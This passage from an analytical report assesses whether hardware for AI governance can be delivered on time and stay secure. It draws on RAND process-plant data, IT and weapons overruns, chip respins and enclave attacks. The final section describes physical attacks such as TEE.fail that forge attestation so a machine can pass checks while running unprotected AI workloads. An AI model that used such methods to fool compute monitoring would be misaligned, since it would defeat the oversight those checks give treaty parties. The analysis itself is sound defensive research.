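Here output is a percentage of design capacity. *N* is the number of steps that nobody has used commercially, whereas in the cost equation it was a share of cost. *W* is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with waste handling during development. *Z* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

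Engineers use heat and mass balance equations to calculate how much material and energy will flow through each part of a plant, and size the equipment accordingly. *B* is the percentage of these equations based on measurements from earlier plants. The others come from theory or are unknown.

For an invented plant with three new steps, 40 percent of its balance equations known from earlier plants, a waste score of 2 and no solids, the calculation is:

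85.8 − 29.1 + 13.2 − 8.2 = 61.7

The plant should therefore produce about 62 percent of its design capacity, give or take 9 points. It would produce about 81 percent with one new step, and about 44 percent with three new steps and solids to process.

The number of new steps alone explains about 45 percent of the variation in output, and adding *B* raises this to 80 percent. This surprised Merrow and colleagues, who had expected *B* to measure much the same thing as that number. They suspect that *B* reflects where in the plant the new step is. If the first of ten steps is new, engineers have to guess what it will send to the other nine, whereas if only the last is new, they still know what will flow through the first nine.

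This also helps explain why the 15 plants that processed solids averaged only 49 percent of capacity, compared with 84 percent for the rest. About 18 points of that 35-point gap come from the solids term. Another 14 come from the balance equations, because the solids plants had measured data for only 26 percent of their equations, compared with 69 percent for the other plants. Solids are harder to measure and model, and small tests are less useful for predicting how they will behave in a large plant.

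### Why the number of new steps matters more than their cost

The share of a plant's cost that goes to new technology predicts cost growth better than any other single measure of innovation. It predicts output poorly, with a correlation of −0.33, compared with −0.67 for the number of new steps.

A plant's steps depend on one another, so if one important unit stops, the whole plant may have to stop, whether that unit cost $1 million or $100 million. If each new step has an independent 10 percent chance of a fault that stops production, the chance of avoiding such a fault is 90 percent for a plant with one new step, 73 percent with three, and 59 percent with five. A unit's cost matters more in the cost equation, because an unexpected problem in an expensive part of the plant usually costs more to fix.

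The same reasoning explains why the number of new steps predicts output better than the proportion of steps that are new. Three new steps threaten output about as much in a plant of twenty steps as in a plant of five, provided that the proven steps are reliable. The proven steps seem to have been reliable, because the total number of steps had no effect on output once RAND accounted for the new ones. Plant size had no effect either.

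Many firms in the study had introduced several innovations at once when they could have tried them one at a time. Merrow and colleagues think combining innovations makes sense only if the expected profit is large enough to absorb a bad result, or if the firm is building the plant mainly to learn from it. The plants that ran below 40 percent of capacity had at least four new steps and little measured data for their balance equations.

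Pilot plants did not solve the problem. In its equations, RAND counts a step as new until somebody has used it commercially, even if it has worked in a pilot plant. RAND's view is that a demonstration must use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant's to reduce the risk much.

A second commercial plant should do much better than the first, because its steps are no longer new and engineers can measure the flows in the original. But this happens only if the firm waits to see how the first plant runs, passes what it learns to the second plant's designers, and resists adding improvements. A firm that builds the second plant before the first is running may repeat the first plant's mistakes.

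### Start-up and delay

RAND's 1981 data cover delay in less detail than cost. The firms planned an average of about three and a half months for start-up, the period in which engineers test the finished plant and fix its faults. Start-up took an average of seven months, a schedule slip of 2.0. Most of the plants finished it within four months, but the slowest took 34, so a few very long delays must account for much of the slip. A firm planning one of these plants would have been wise to prepare for a very long delay, even though a small one was more likely.

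The other stages varied widely too:

| Stage | Average length (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition | 14 | 0–54 |
| Engineering | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

The averages do not add up to the length of a typical project, because firms often start construction before they finish the engineering. Design errors rarely delayed construction and usually stayed hidden until start-up, when the owner had already paid for the whole plant. Firms had rushed the early stages of several of the projects with the longest delays.

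Five years later, RAND's *Understanding process plant schedule slippage and startup costs* (Myers, Shangraw and Devey, 1986) examined what delays the construction and start-up of process plants and how much start-up costs.

In more recent data from IPA's projects, Merrow found no apparent relationship between new technology and schedule slip. Firms give projects with new technology high priority and plenty of resources, though, and almost half of the significantly innovative ones had permission to spend extra money to save time, compared with about 30 percent of all projects. The priority and extra spending may have offset delays caused by the new technology, so the finding is not a good guide to projects without that kind of priority.

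Much of the waiting also happens before the main project begins, while engineers gather the data they need to design it. For chemical processes, IPA compared process development units, which test a few steps, with integrated pilot plants, which test all the steps together.

| | Process development unit | Integrated pilot plant |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost (2024 dollars) | $8 million | $15 million |
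| Average time from early planning to the end of start-up | 28 months | 29 months |
| Supplied the essential data | 40% of the time | 70% of the time |

The median cost divided by the success rate is about $20 million per success for both kinds of facility, so the smaller one isn't really cheaper per success. It also fails more often, and each failure takes more than two years.

Skipping the pilot test can be worse. Merrow describes a plastics recycling project whose chemistry had worked well in the laboratory on simulated waste. Partway through the commercial project, the team discovered that real waste plastic contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. The process could not handle one of the contaminants, so the team had to stop and build a pilot plant after all.

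A plant that starts late may then take years to work properly. In RAND's sample, output started at about 40 percent of capacity in the first three months and improved quickly, but nearly levelled off by the end of the first year. Merrow and colleagues thought a plant that still worked badly after 12 months was unlikely to improve much without expensive rebuilding. Hess (1985) found in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that innovative process plants typically needed four or five years to fix basic performance problems.

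An early shortfall is costly even if the plant eventually recovers. In one of RAND's examples, a shale oil plant that ran at 85 percent of capacity throughout its life could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel. If it ran at 30 percent for the first three years and 90 percent after that, the oil would have to sell for more than $50 a barrel to give the same return.

### Do the equations work on other plants?

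The cost equation explains 83 percent of the variation in the ratios, and the output equation explains 90 percent of the variation in output. However, RAND measured these fits on the same plants it had used to write the equations. An equation fitted to 43 plants will almost always fit them better than it fits a new plant.

RAND also had hundreds of facts to choose from and tried many combinations, so some may be in the equations partly by luck. This seems especially likely for the three easily forgotten items in the cost equation, because they came from a checklist of more than twenty and none of the others helped to predict anything. RAND suspects that the three items stand in for how detailed the estimate was overall.

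The 106 cost estimates also provide less evidence than 106 independent estimates would, because they come from 40 plants. A single unexpected problem at a plant would have made several of its estimates too low.

The scores for impurities and waste may also be biased by hindsight. RAND presents them as judgments a firm could make early on, but it collected them between 1978 and 1980, when the average plant had been complete for more than six years. An engineer who knows that a plant failed may well remember its development as more difficult than it seemed at the time. When RAND tried its scales on projects still in development, engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. This suggests that the questions were clear, but engineers who agree can still be wrong about the future.

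Most importantly, the study included only completed plants. An abandoned project has no final cost or output, so it cannot appear in either equation. RAND's figures therefore describe the cost and output of pioneer plants that are finished, and do not estimate the chance that a project will be abandoned. Merrow gives a recent example of an unfinished project, a large one to make aviation fuel from biological materials. The team skipped the pilot plant to save time and tried to make up for the missing data with extra equipment. Late in detailed engineering, they accepted that they could not make the heat and mass balances add up and paused the project indefinitely.

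Nobody seems to have published a proper test of the equations, which would score new projects before construction, calculate the predictions and compare them with the results. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to apply the equations. *An Analysis of the Cost, Schedule, and Performance of the Baseline SRC-I* (Hess, Hayashi and colleagues, 1983) uses them to assess a proposed coal-processing plant, but there was no finished plant to check the forecast against.

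IPA's later projects come closest to a test, although IPA did not rerun RAND's equations on them. They allow a rough comparison of how much output a plant loses in the second half of its first year:

| Change to the plant | RAND, 1981 | IPA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One more new step, liquids or gases | 9.7% of capacity | 2.6% |
| One more new step, uniform solids | 9.7% | Nearly 8% |
| First-ever link between two proven steps | No effect found | 4.7% |

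New steps reduce output in both datasets, but the effect on plants that process liquids or gases is much larger in RAND's. Three new steps would lower such a plant's output by 29 percent of capacity on RAND's figures and by about 8 percent on IPA's. This may partly be because RAND sought out innovative plants, whereas about half of IPA's 1,300 projects had no new steps, only new links between proven ones. IPA's figures for solids are closer to RAND's. With three new steps, plants processing uniform solids averaged 65 percent of planned output, and those processing mixed solids, such as municipal waste, averaged less than half.

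The new links matter because project teams often assume that connecting two proven technologies involves no innovation. RAND expected such links to cause trouble and was surprised to find no effect, but its sample was probably too small to detect one.

This later evidence is not independent, because Merrow led both pieces of work and IPA sells advice on how to run such projects. IPA's data are also confidential. Hollmann's *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* reports that large projects in the chemical industries exceed their approved budgets by an average of 21 percent, and that one in ten does so by more than 70 percent. The average is close to what RAND's data imply, which is a final cost of about 1.2 times the estimate made during engineering, when firms usually approve the money. The match is partly a coincidence, because Hollmann's average is not limited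 to pioneer plants. Still, it suggests that overruns of this size are normal even after a firm has done a good deal of design work.

Merrow and colleagues warned against treating their coefficients as exact values for other plants, and said the uncertainty is greater for projects less like the average plant in their sample. They advised firms to fit similar equations to their own past projects. The warning is needed because, for a plant with no new steps, complete balance data and no waste problems, the output equation gives production of 119 percent of design capacity.

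They nevertheless thought that using the equations with care might be better than relying on conventional estimates, which are wrong in a predictable direction. Even if the coefficients are inaccurate, the equations may distinguish high-risk projects from low-risk ones. Governance hardware has no finished projects of its own, so it is safer to use the equations to rank its projects by risk than to rely on the numbers they produce.

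## How far do software, weapons and chip projects overrun?

Chemical plants differ greatly from microchips, so a forecast for governance hardware should also use evidence from closer fields. Almost every proposed device contains software and a chip, and weapons, like treaty monitors, have to work against an opponent. Researchers and auditors have collected plenty of data on all three, but they measure overruns in different ways, so averaging their figures would be a mistake.

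### Software: most projects are fine and a few are disasters

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compiled data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost a total of $56.5 billion in 2015 prices. About half the records came from 29 organisations that agreed to share them, and the rest came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests.

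For 4,677 of the projects, they had enough data to divide the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case, the last version of the plan before managers commit the money. A result of 1.5 means that the project cost 50 percent more than planned. (This is the opposite way up from RAND's ratio for process plants.)

The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its managers expected, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The mean ratio was 1.8. The worst case was a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times the estimate.

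A small example shows how the mean and median can be so far apart. Suppose an agency runs ten projects, each with a budget of $1 million:

| Project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost ($ million) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 |

The median is 1.0 and the mean is 1.8, as in the real data. Without the tenth project, the mean would be 1.0. If the tenth had cost $18 million, the mean would be 2.7 and the median would still be 1.0.

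The P80 in this example is 1.1, because eight of the ten projects cost $1.1 million or less. An agency that gave every project a 10 percent reserve would have covered those eight but still been $7 million short overall. Budgeting at the P80 protects against ordinary overruns but does very little against overruns large enough to ruin a programme.

### What a fat tail means

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that IT cost overruns follow a power law once the actual cost is more than twice the estimate. Under their best fit, the share of projects above that threshold that cost more than *x* times the estimate is (*x*/2)^(−1.3).

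They counted 495 projects in this tail, which is 11 percent of the 4,677. (The paper gives the share as 26.5 percent, but that can only refer to some smaller group.) Combining the count with the formula gives rough odds:

| Actual cost ÷ estimate | Share of tail projects above it | Share of all projects above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 11% |
| 4 | 41% | 4% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5% |

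Under this formula, a project that has already cost twice its estimate has a 41 percent chance of reaching four times, and one that has reached four times has the same chance of reaching eight. Another doubling therefore doesn't become less likely as the overrun grows. If the ratio of actual to estimated cost instead followed a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a project that had doubled in cost would have about a one in 23 million chance of doubling again.

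The formula also implies that the tail accounts for practically the whole average overrun. A power law of this shape has a mean of 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7. If 11 percent of projects average 8.7, they contribute about 0.95 to the overall mean of 1.8, and the other 89 percent must average roughly 1.0.

It is still uncertain how fat the tail is. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues resampled their data, the point where the power law begins averaged 2.05, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Ratios above 10 were also more common than their best fit predicts, so the lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. Under the best fit, the variance is undefined, so the sample standard deviation does not converge however many projects you add. If a forecaster calculates a mean and adds two standard deviations as a safety margin, the result depends mainly on whether the sample includes an extreme overrun.

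Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one component forces changes in its neighbours, which force further changes elsewhere. In their computer simulation, such chain reactions produced large overruns. This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it caused the overruns in the data. The explanation fits RAND's finding that a process plant's output depends heavily on its number of new steps. A guarantee processor would have many such dependencies, since it must work with an accelerator, its memory, its firmware, the network and a sealed enclosure.

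### How far to trust the software figures

Actual results are probably worse than the published ones. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records and share them may also run their projects better. The dataset also leaves out terminated projects.

Most of the projects were also small and fairly routine. The median estimate was $0.7 million, and one of the largest groups was standard business software packages, which had a mean ratio of only 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the miscellaneous "other" category. The median ratio of 1.0 for work like this is not a sensible P50 for a device that nobody has built before.

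Delay is harder to estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that schedule overruns also had power-law tails in the subset of projects with schedule data. Among the earlier studies they review, one of 106 software projects at a single company found that work took twice as long as estimated on average, while several others found average delays of a little over 20 percent. Across these studies, the mean ratio of actual to estimated time for software ranges from about 1.2 to 2.0.

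The size of cost overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years of data. These projects do not show whether AI coding tools have changed it since 2014.

### Weapons: a slow and expensive record

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Defense Department's most expensive weapon programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of them, with a combined planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion.

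Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 reported increases totalling $122 billion, 16 reported decreases totalling $47 billion, and ten reported no change. These figures cover changes since the previous assessment, so they measure how often estimates are still rising but not how far a typical programme ends up above its first estimate. They include no equivalent of the 1.0 median and 1.8 mean for IT.

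Some of the increases come from larger orders rather than overruns in the ordinary sense. The Ford-class aircraft carrier had one of the largest increases because the Navy now plans to buy more ships. GAO also found that the cost of 85 major programmes rose by $64 billion between 2018 and 2019, mainly because the Pentagon decided to buy more of certain weapons, HSToday reported.

Cancellations distort the figures in the other direction. The Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle shows a cost decrease of 62 percent because the Army cancelled it after more than seven years. GAO leaves it out of its list of the largest decreases.

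The record on time is clearer. Among the major programmes, 43 had reached "initial operational capability", the point at which some military units have the weapon and can use and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it but had public target dates, and were scheduled to take an average of 149 months. These figures are total durations, not schedule slips, but they give reason to doubt that a government would develop complicated security hardware in two or three years.

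Official dates are often the last to change. GAO looked more closely at 32 of the programmes and found that two had formally delayed initial capability by more than a year, while eight others had postponed the tests or production decisions that come before it. The Columbia-class submarine's official date had slipped by six months, although the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. Anyone tracking a governance device should therefore pay more attention to its test dates than to its announced delivery date.

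A few programmes deliver nothing, or only a fraction of what the sponsor ordered. After years of design instability, the Navy cut its order for Constellation-class frigates from 20 to two. The OCX ground control system for GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion by late 2025, when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. OCX is a worrying precedent for governance hardware because both are largely software and electronics. In 2019, GAO found that OCX's developers were not acting on user feedback and that a list of unresolved problems was growing.

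According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the most expensive weapon programmes have consistently exceeded their estimates and delivery schedules since 1990.

### Starting with immature technology

GAO's most useful comparison for governance hardware is the middle tier of acquisition, a Pentagon fast track for programmes intended to finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they joined, meaning technologies at readiness level 6 or lower. Some of these technologies were at level 3 or 4.

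Nine weapons programmes that began with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. Eight programmes were still on the fast track, and seven of those still had immature technology. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter joined the fast track with its critical technologies at technology readiness level 7 or higher and entered full-rate production within five years.

This evidence is weaker than it first seems. GAO says that "some" programmes with mature technology did better, but its main example is the F-15EX, an updated version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s. Programmes that start with immature technology also tend to attempt something harder, and might have taken longer under any plan. Still, fast-track programmes that started with technology below level 7 have so far usually not produced a usable product within five years.

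Ansari puts guarantee processors, embedded off-switches and attestation that can resist a state at levels 2 to 3, no more mature than the least mature technologies on the fast track. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofitted guarantee processor would take two to four years, which is faster than the Pentagon typically manages from a more advanced starting point. The project's smaller size is an advantage, though. Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million, while a major weapon programme costs more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy. A small team can build a prototype, test it and build another if it fails in the time a large programme needs to agree on its requirements.

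Readiness ratings can mislead. Since 2018, 11 fast-track programmes have begun without identifying their critical technologies. One of them, the XM30 infantry vehicle, identified its critical technologies only after seven years, and several turned out to be immature. GAO also makes an exception for satellites, treating level 6 as mature because realistic tests in space are difficult. Governance hardware has a similar testing problem, since its designers cannot easily arrange a full-scale attack by a hostile state. Making the same exception for it would be dangerous, because a treaty relies on the hardware's untested ability to resist such an attack.

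### Chips: getting it wrong the first time

Before sending a design to a factory, chip designers check it by simulation and other methods, which is called verification. The factory then makes a set of masks, plates that carry the circuit pattern, and uses them to print the circuits onto silicon. If tests on the first chips reveal a fault, the designers may need a respin, in which they correct the design, order new masks and have the chip made again. A project achieves "first-silicon success" if it reaches production without a respin.

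Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Only 5 percent of those working on conventional chips reported first-silicon success.

The earlier figures below come from Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2022) and from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, which reports the 2024 results.

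| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier result | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that in 2024 the survey stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists and began using a sample provider, so figures from before and after are not directly comparable. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes that year's sample as drawn from purchased industry lists, which sounds like the old method.

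The drop from 14 to 5 percent is easier to trust because Siemens used the same approach in both years. Five percent of 320 is 16 people, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 percent. But Siemens has a commercial interest in showing that verification is hard. The 2026 sample also contained many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which would be a flaw for most purposes but makes the survey more relevant here, because governance functions would go into those chips.

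### How much time does a respin cost?

A respin does not necessarily make a project late. Semiconductor Engineering quotes an executive at Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. This helps explain why more projects need a respin than miss their schedules.

How long a respin delays a chip depends on how much of the design has to change and how soon the factory can fit in another run. Nvidia's repair of its Blackwell chip, a fairly limited change, reportedly caused a delay of three months or more. If each respin adds three months, a chip that needed three respins when its plan allowed for one would arrive six months late. An 18-month project would then take 24 months, a schedule slip of 1.33.

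That is mild compared with the worst software and weapons projects. The delay would be much more serious for a governance device that had to pass certification, or inspection by a treaty partner, after each respin. Adding three months of outside checks to each of those two unplanned rounds would bring the delay to a year.

The Synopsys executive attributes 70 percent of respins to design errors that follow from changes in the specification. Negotiators, rather than the usual engineers and customers, would decide what a treaty device must measure, and they might well change their minds after the designers had started.

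Siemens EDA warns against blaming the decline on any one cause. Its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that faults increasingly arise at the interfaces between separately tested parts, such as hardware, firmware and security features. A guarantee processor consists almost entirely of such interfaces.

Of the FPGA participants who answered the question, 98 percent reported that at least one significant bug had escaped testing and reached production. Such a bug is a nuisance in an ordinary product, where the makers may be able to fix it with an update, but in a device that guards secrets it could let an attacker in.

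First-silicon success fell despite the use of AI tools, though they might eventually reverse the trend. In 2026, 83 percent of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated into their work.

### Nvidia's Blackwell delay

According to CRN's *Nvidia*, reports appeared in early August 2024 that Nvidia was delaying Blackwell, its next generation of AI chips, by at least three months because of technical problems. Later that month Nvidia confirmed that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve production yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

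The flaw was relatively mild, because the chip still worked. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a design flaw had kept the yield low and that this was "100% NVIDIA's fault". Huang added that a Blackwell computer needed seven different new chips, all of which had to go into production at the same time. Many of the process plants that RAND studied got into trouble by combining innovations in the same way.

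Nvidia recovered quickly from the delay to its Blackwell chips. TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates their release to early December, about four months after the first reports of a delay. The chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending 26 January 2025, or 28 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $39.3 billion. Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history.

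Few developers of governance hardware could expect a rescue like this. Nvidia had an enormous financial incentive, customers waiting to buy, and the full attention of its manufacturer, TSMC. It also knew it had a problem, because low yield shows up as soon as the factory tests the chips, whereas a security flaw may produce no symptoms until somebody exploits it.

The equipment around the chip can also cause trouble. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported an analyst firm's claim that a large circuit board was holding up the next server rack design from Nvidia, the world's leading AI chip company. Nvidia denied any delay and said that its plans had not changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). Retrofitted governance devices would have to fit into the same crowded racks.

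### Why are estimates too low?

One explanation for overruns is honest optimism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a planning fallacy, in which people rely too heavily on the inside view, meaning the details of their own project rather than the record of similar ones. Others, including Flyvbjerg in work on large public projects, put much of the blame on sponsors who deliberately understate their estimates because they fear a realistic figure would stop the project. A third explanation is that nobody knows enough at the start to make a good estimate.

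Deliberate understatement does happen. RAND, for example, excluded some estimates because managers had ordered them lowered. The Pentagon's budget process also encourages understatement, because programmes have to secure long-term funding before anyone knows exactly what the military needs.

But it cannot be the whole story. A company that designs a chip with its own money gains little by deceiving itself about the delivery date, yet three-quarters of chip projects were late in 2024. (Managers inside the company may still compete for its money, so the incentive doesn't vanish.)

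The IT data offer another test. If sponsors routinely shaded their estimates to win approval, the typical project should overrun, and it doesn't. One might also expect government projects, with their more political budgets, to have a clearly higher median than private ones:

| IT projects | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Public | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The medians are close, and most of the gap is in the means. This suggests that governments have more or worse extreme overruns, not that they deliberately lower every estimate. The test is imperfect because an estimate in a final business case may come after the hardest arguments over funding. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe these budgets as the result of negotiation within the organisation, which can raise a figure as well as lower it.

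The fact that early estimates are nearly always too low does not prove dishonesty. Vague plans leave things out, as RAND suggested, and planners rarely budget for a component that the project turns out not to need. Honest estimates made with little information are therefore mostly too low.

Poor information looks like the biggest problem in forecasting governance hardware. The published timetables describe devices with no final specification, no certification standard and no agreed customer. Optimism probably makes the forecasts worse, since most of them come from people who want the devices to exist. Deliberate understatement may become more important once large budgets are at stake. A government that dislikes a treaty could also do the opposite and exaggerate how long the hardware will take.

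Adding a standard uplift to every estimate works reasonably well against honest errors, but a dishonest sponsor who expects the uplift can start from a lower number. The only real defence against that is an estimate from somebody with nothing to gain.

### Which estimate is the baseline?

Critics of overrun statistics, such as the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object that the results depend heavily on which early estimate the researcher chooses. Suppose engineers first guess that a device will cost $20 million. After two years of design work they ask for $50 million, the government approves it, and the final bill is $60 million. The project cost three times its first estimate but 1.2 times its approved budget.

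The critics have a point, as Blackwell illustrates. Huang said on a 2024 Nvidia earnings call that the platform would start shipping in the second quarter, Quartz reported. Nvidia later said the second half of the year, and Fortune (2024) noted that fourth-quarter shipments would still meet that promise, though at the late end. One August press report had compared the fourth quarter with the third.

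| Baseline for Blackwell | Delay |
|---|---|
| Second quarter | Two quarters |
| Third quarter | One quarter |
| "Second half of the year" | None |

Even the two-quarter figure is debatable, because it depends on whether a sample counts as a shipment. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* quotes Nvidia's finance chief as saying that the company shipped customer samples in the second quarter. Governance chips raise the same problem of defining "delivery".

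The main datasets differ in just this way:

| Data | Baseline | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's process plants | Estimates from five stages, the earliest during research | Cost, after removing inflation and changes of plan |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues' IT projects | Final business case | Cost of finished projects |
| GAO's annual cost changes | The previous assessment | Planned cost, including larger or smaller orders |
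| Siemens EDA's chip surveys | The project's original schedule | Whether the project was late |

However, the overruns remain whichever baseline is used. In RAND's data, the same group of plants cost about 2.5 times the estimates made at the research stage and 1.1 times those made at the end of engineering. Both figures are correct, and each is useful to someone making a decision at that stage.

Governance hardware is still at an early stage. No government has approved a final business case for a guarantee processor, so the IT median of 1.0 does not apply to today's estimates. RAND's early-stage figure fits better, even though the plants it covers are less similar to governance hardware than IT projects are. If a funded team later builds a working prototype against a fixed specification and publishes a new estimate, the uplift applied to it should be much smaller.

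## Have secure enclaves delivered the security they promised?

A governance device could arrive on time and within budget but still fail to stop a cheater. Secure enclaves are the best available evidence on that risk because Intel, AMD and Nvidia have sold them for years, cloud companies rent them out, and academics compete to break them.

Secure enclaves have mostly delivered the security their makers promise in technical documents, though only with frequent repairs. But those promises exclude most attacks by people who can open the machine, and anyone designing a treaty has to assume that an opponent can open it.

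### From launch to first break

Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection from the main processor to the AI chip.

In this table, a break means a published demonstration on real hardware that someone could read, change or fake something the product protects. A demonstration counts even if it used a method the product's maker had excluded.

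| Product | Opponent it should withstand | First shipped | First published break | Maker's response | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Hostile software on the same machine, including the operating system | 2015 | 2017 | Patches for many flaws; physical attacks excluded | Gone from new desktop and laptop chips from 2021; weaker memory protection on servers |
| AMD SEV | A well-meaning host with flawed software | 2017 | 2018 | A stronger design | SEV-SNP superseded it |
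| AMD SEV-SNP | A hostile host | 2021 | 2021 (physical), 2023 (software) | Patches for software flaws; most physical attacks excluded | No major feature withdrawn |
| Intel TDX | A hostile host | 2023 | 2024 | Patches for software flaws; physical attacks excluded | No major feature withdrawn |
| Nvidia confidential computing | A hostile host | 2023 | 2025 | Physical attacks excluded | Blackwell chips added protection for memory and chip-to-chip links |

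AMD promised more protection with later versions of Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The first versions assumed a "benign but vulnerable" host, as enclaive's *Threat Model* explains, while SEV-SNP treats the host as fully untrusted. In the year SEV-SNP shipped, a team led by security researcher Robert Buhren used physical access to run malicious code that bypassed AMD's protections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*.

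The time from release to first break ranges from a few months to about two years, with a median of roughly one year. These are upper limits, because an intelligence agency that broke an enclave first would have kept quiet. But a first break is often narrow. The 2017 attacks on SGX exploited a kind of leak that Intel had said SGX did not protect against. The more serious failure came in 2018, three years after launch, when researchers extracted the keys that SGX uses to sign attestations. Five related products from three companies are a small sample, but the parties to a treaty that relied on one enclave design for ten years should expect several breaks.

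Intel also weakened SGX when it moved the product from personal computers to servers. The change raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, but it removed the integrity guarantee and the protection against replay, in which an attacker passes off old data as current. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back. Makers of AI chips face a similar temptation to trade security for memory, since their customers want as much fast memory as they can get.

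### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

Academics published three physical attacks on enclaves within about a month in autumn 2025. AMD disclosed another physical weakness in August 2026.

| Attack | What failed | Equipment cost | Did the makers count it as in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Secrecy and integrity of data in SGX and SEV-SNP, on servers with older memory | Under $50 | No |
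| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX attestation, on servers with older memory | Under $1,000 | No |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and Nvidia attestation; secrecy of data in SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | No |
| Flaw in AMD's security processor, August 2026 | Potentially, control of the processor behind SEV-SNP | Not published | No, but AMD patched it |

The Battering RAM figure comes from an Ars Technica report, *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, the backbone of network security* (2025). The WireTap figure comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves.

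TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to treaties. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date and trusted. With it, they could sign false statements that passed Intel's checks. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. A treaty cheater would want something close to this, a valid report of approved work from a machine doing something else.

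The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's system relies on the enclave in the main processor as its anchor of trust, so Nvidia's attestation failed when Intel's did, without anyone having to break the Nvidia chip. A guarantee processor could have the same weakness if it took its keys or software from a less secure component.

Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, but it actually cost less than a hundredth of that. Anyone who argues that a device is safe because attacking it would be too expensive should allow for errors of this size.

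Intel and AMD both said that TEE.fail, a physical attack, was outside what their products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so those chips will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

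The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the makers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel's and AMD's documents did exclude these attacks, but Schneier has a point that many buyers thought they were protected from them. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, another Ars Technica article, describes exaggerated promises and misconceptions among large and small companies that use enclaves. A legislator who requires "confidential computing" without reading the list of excluded attacks could make the same mistake.

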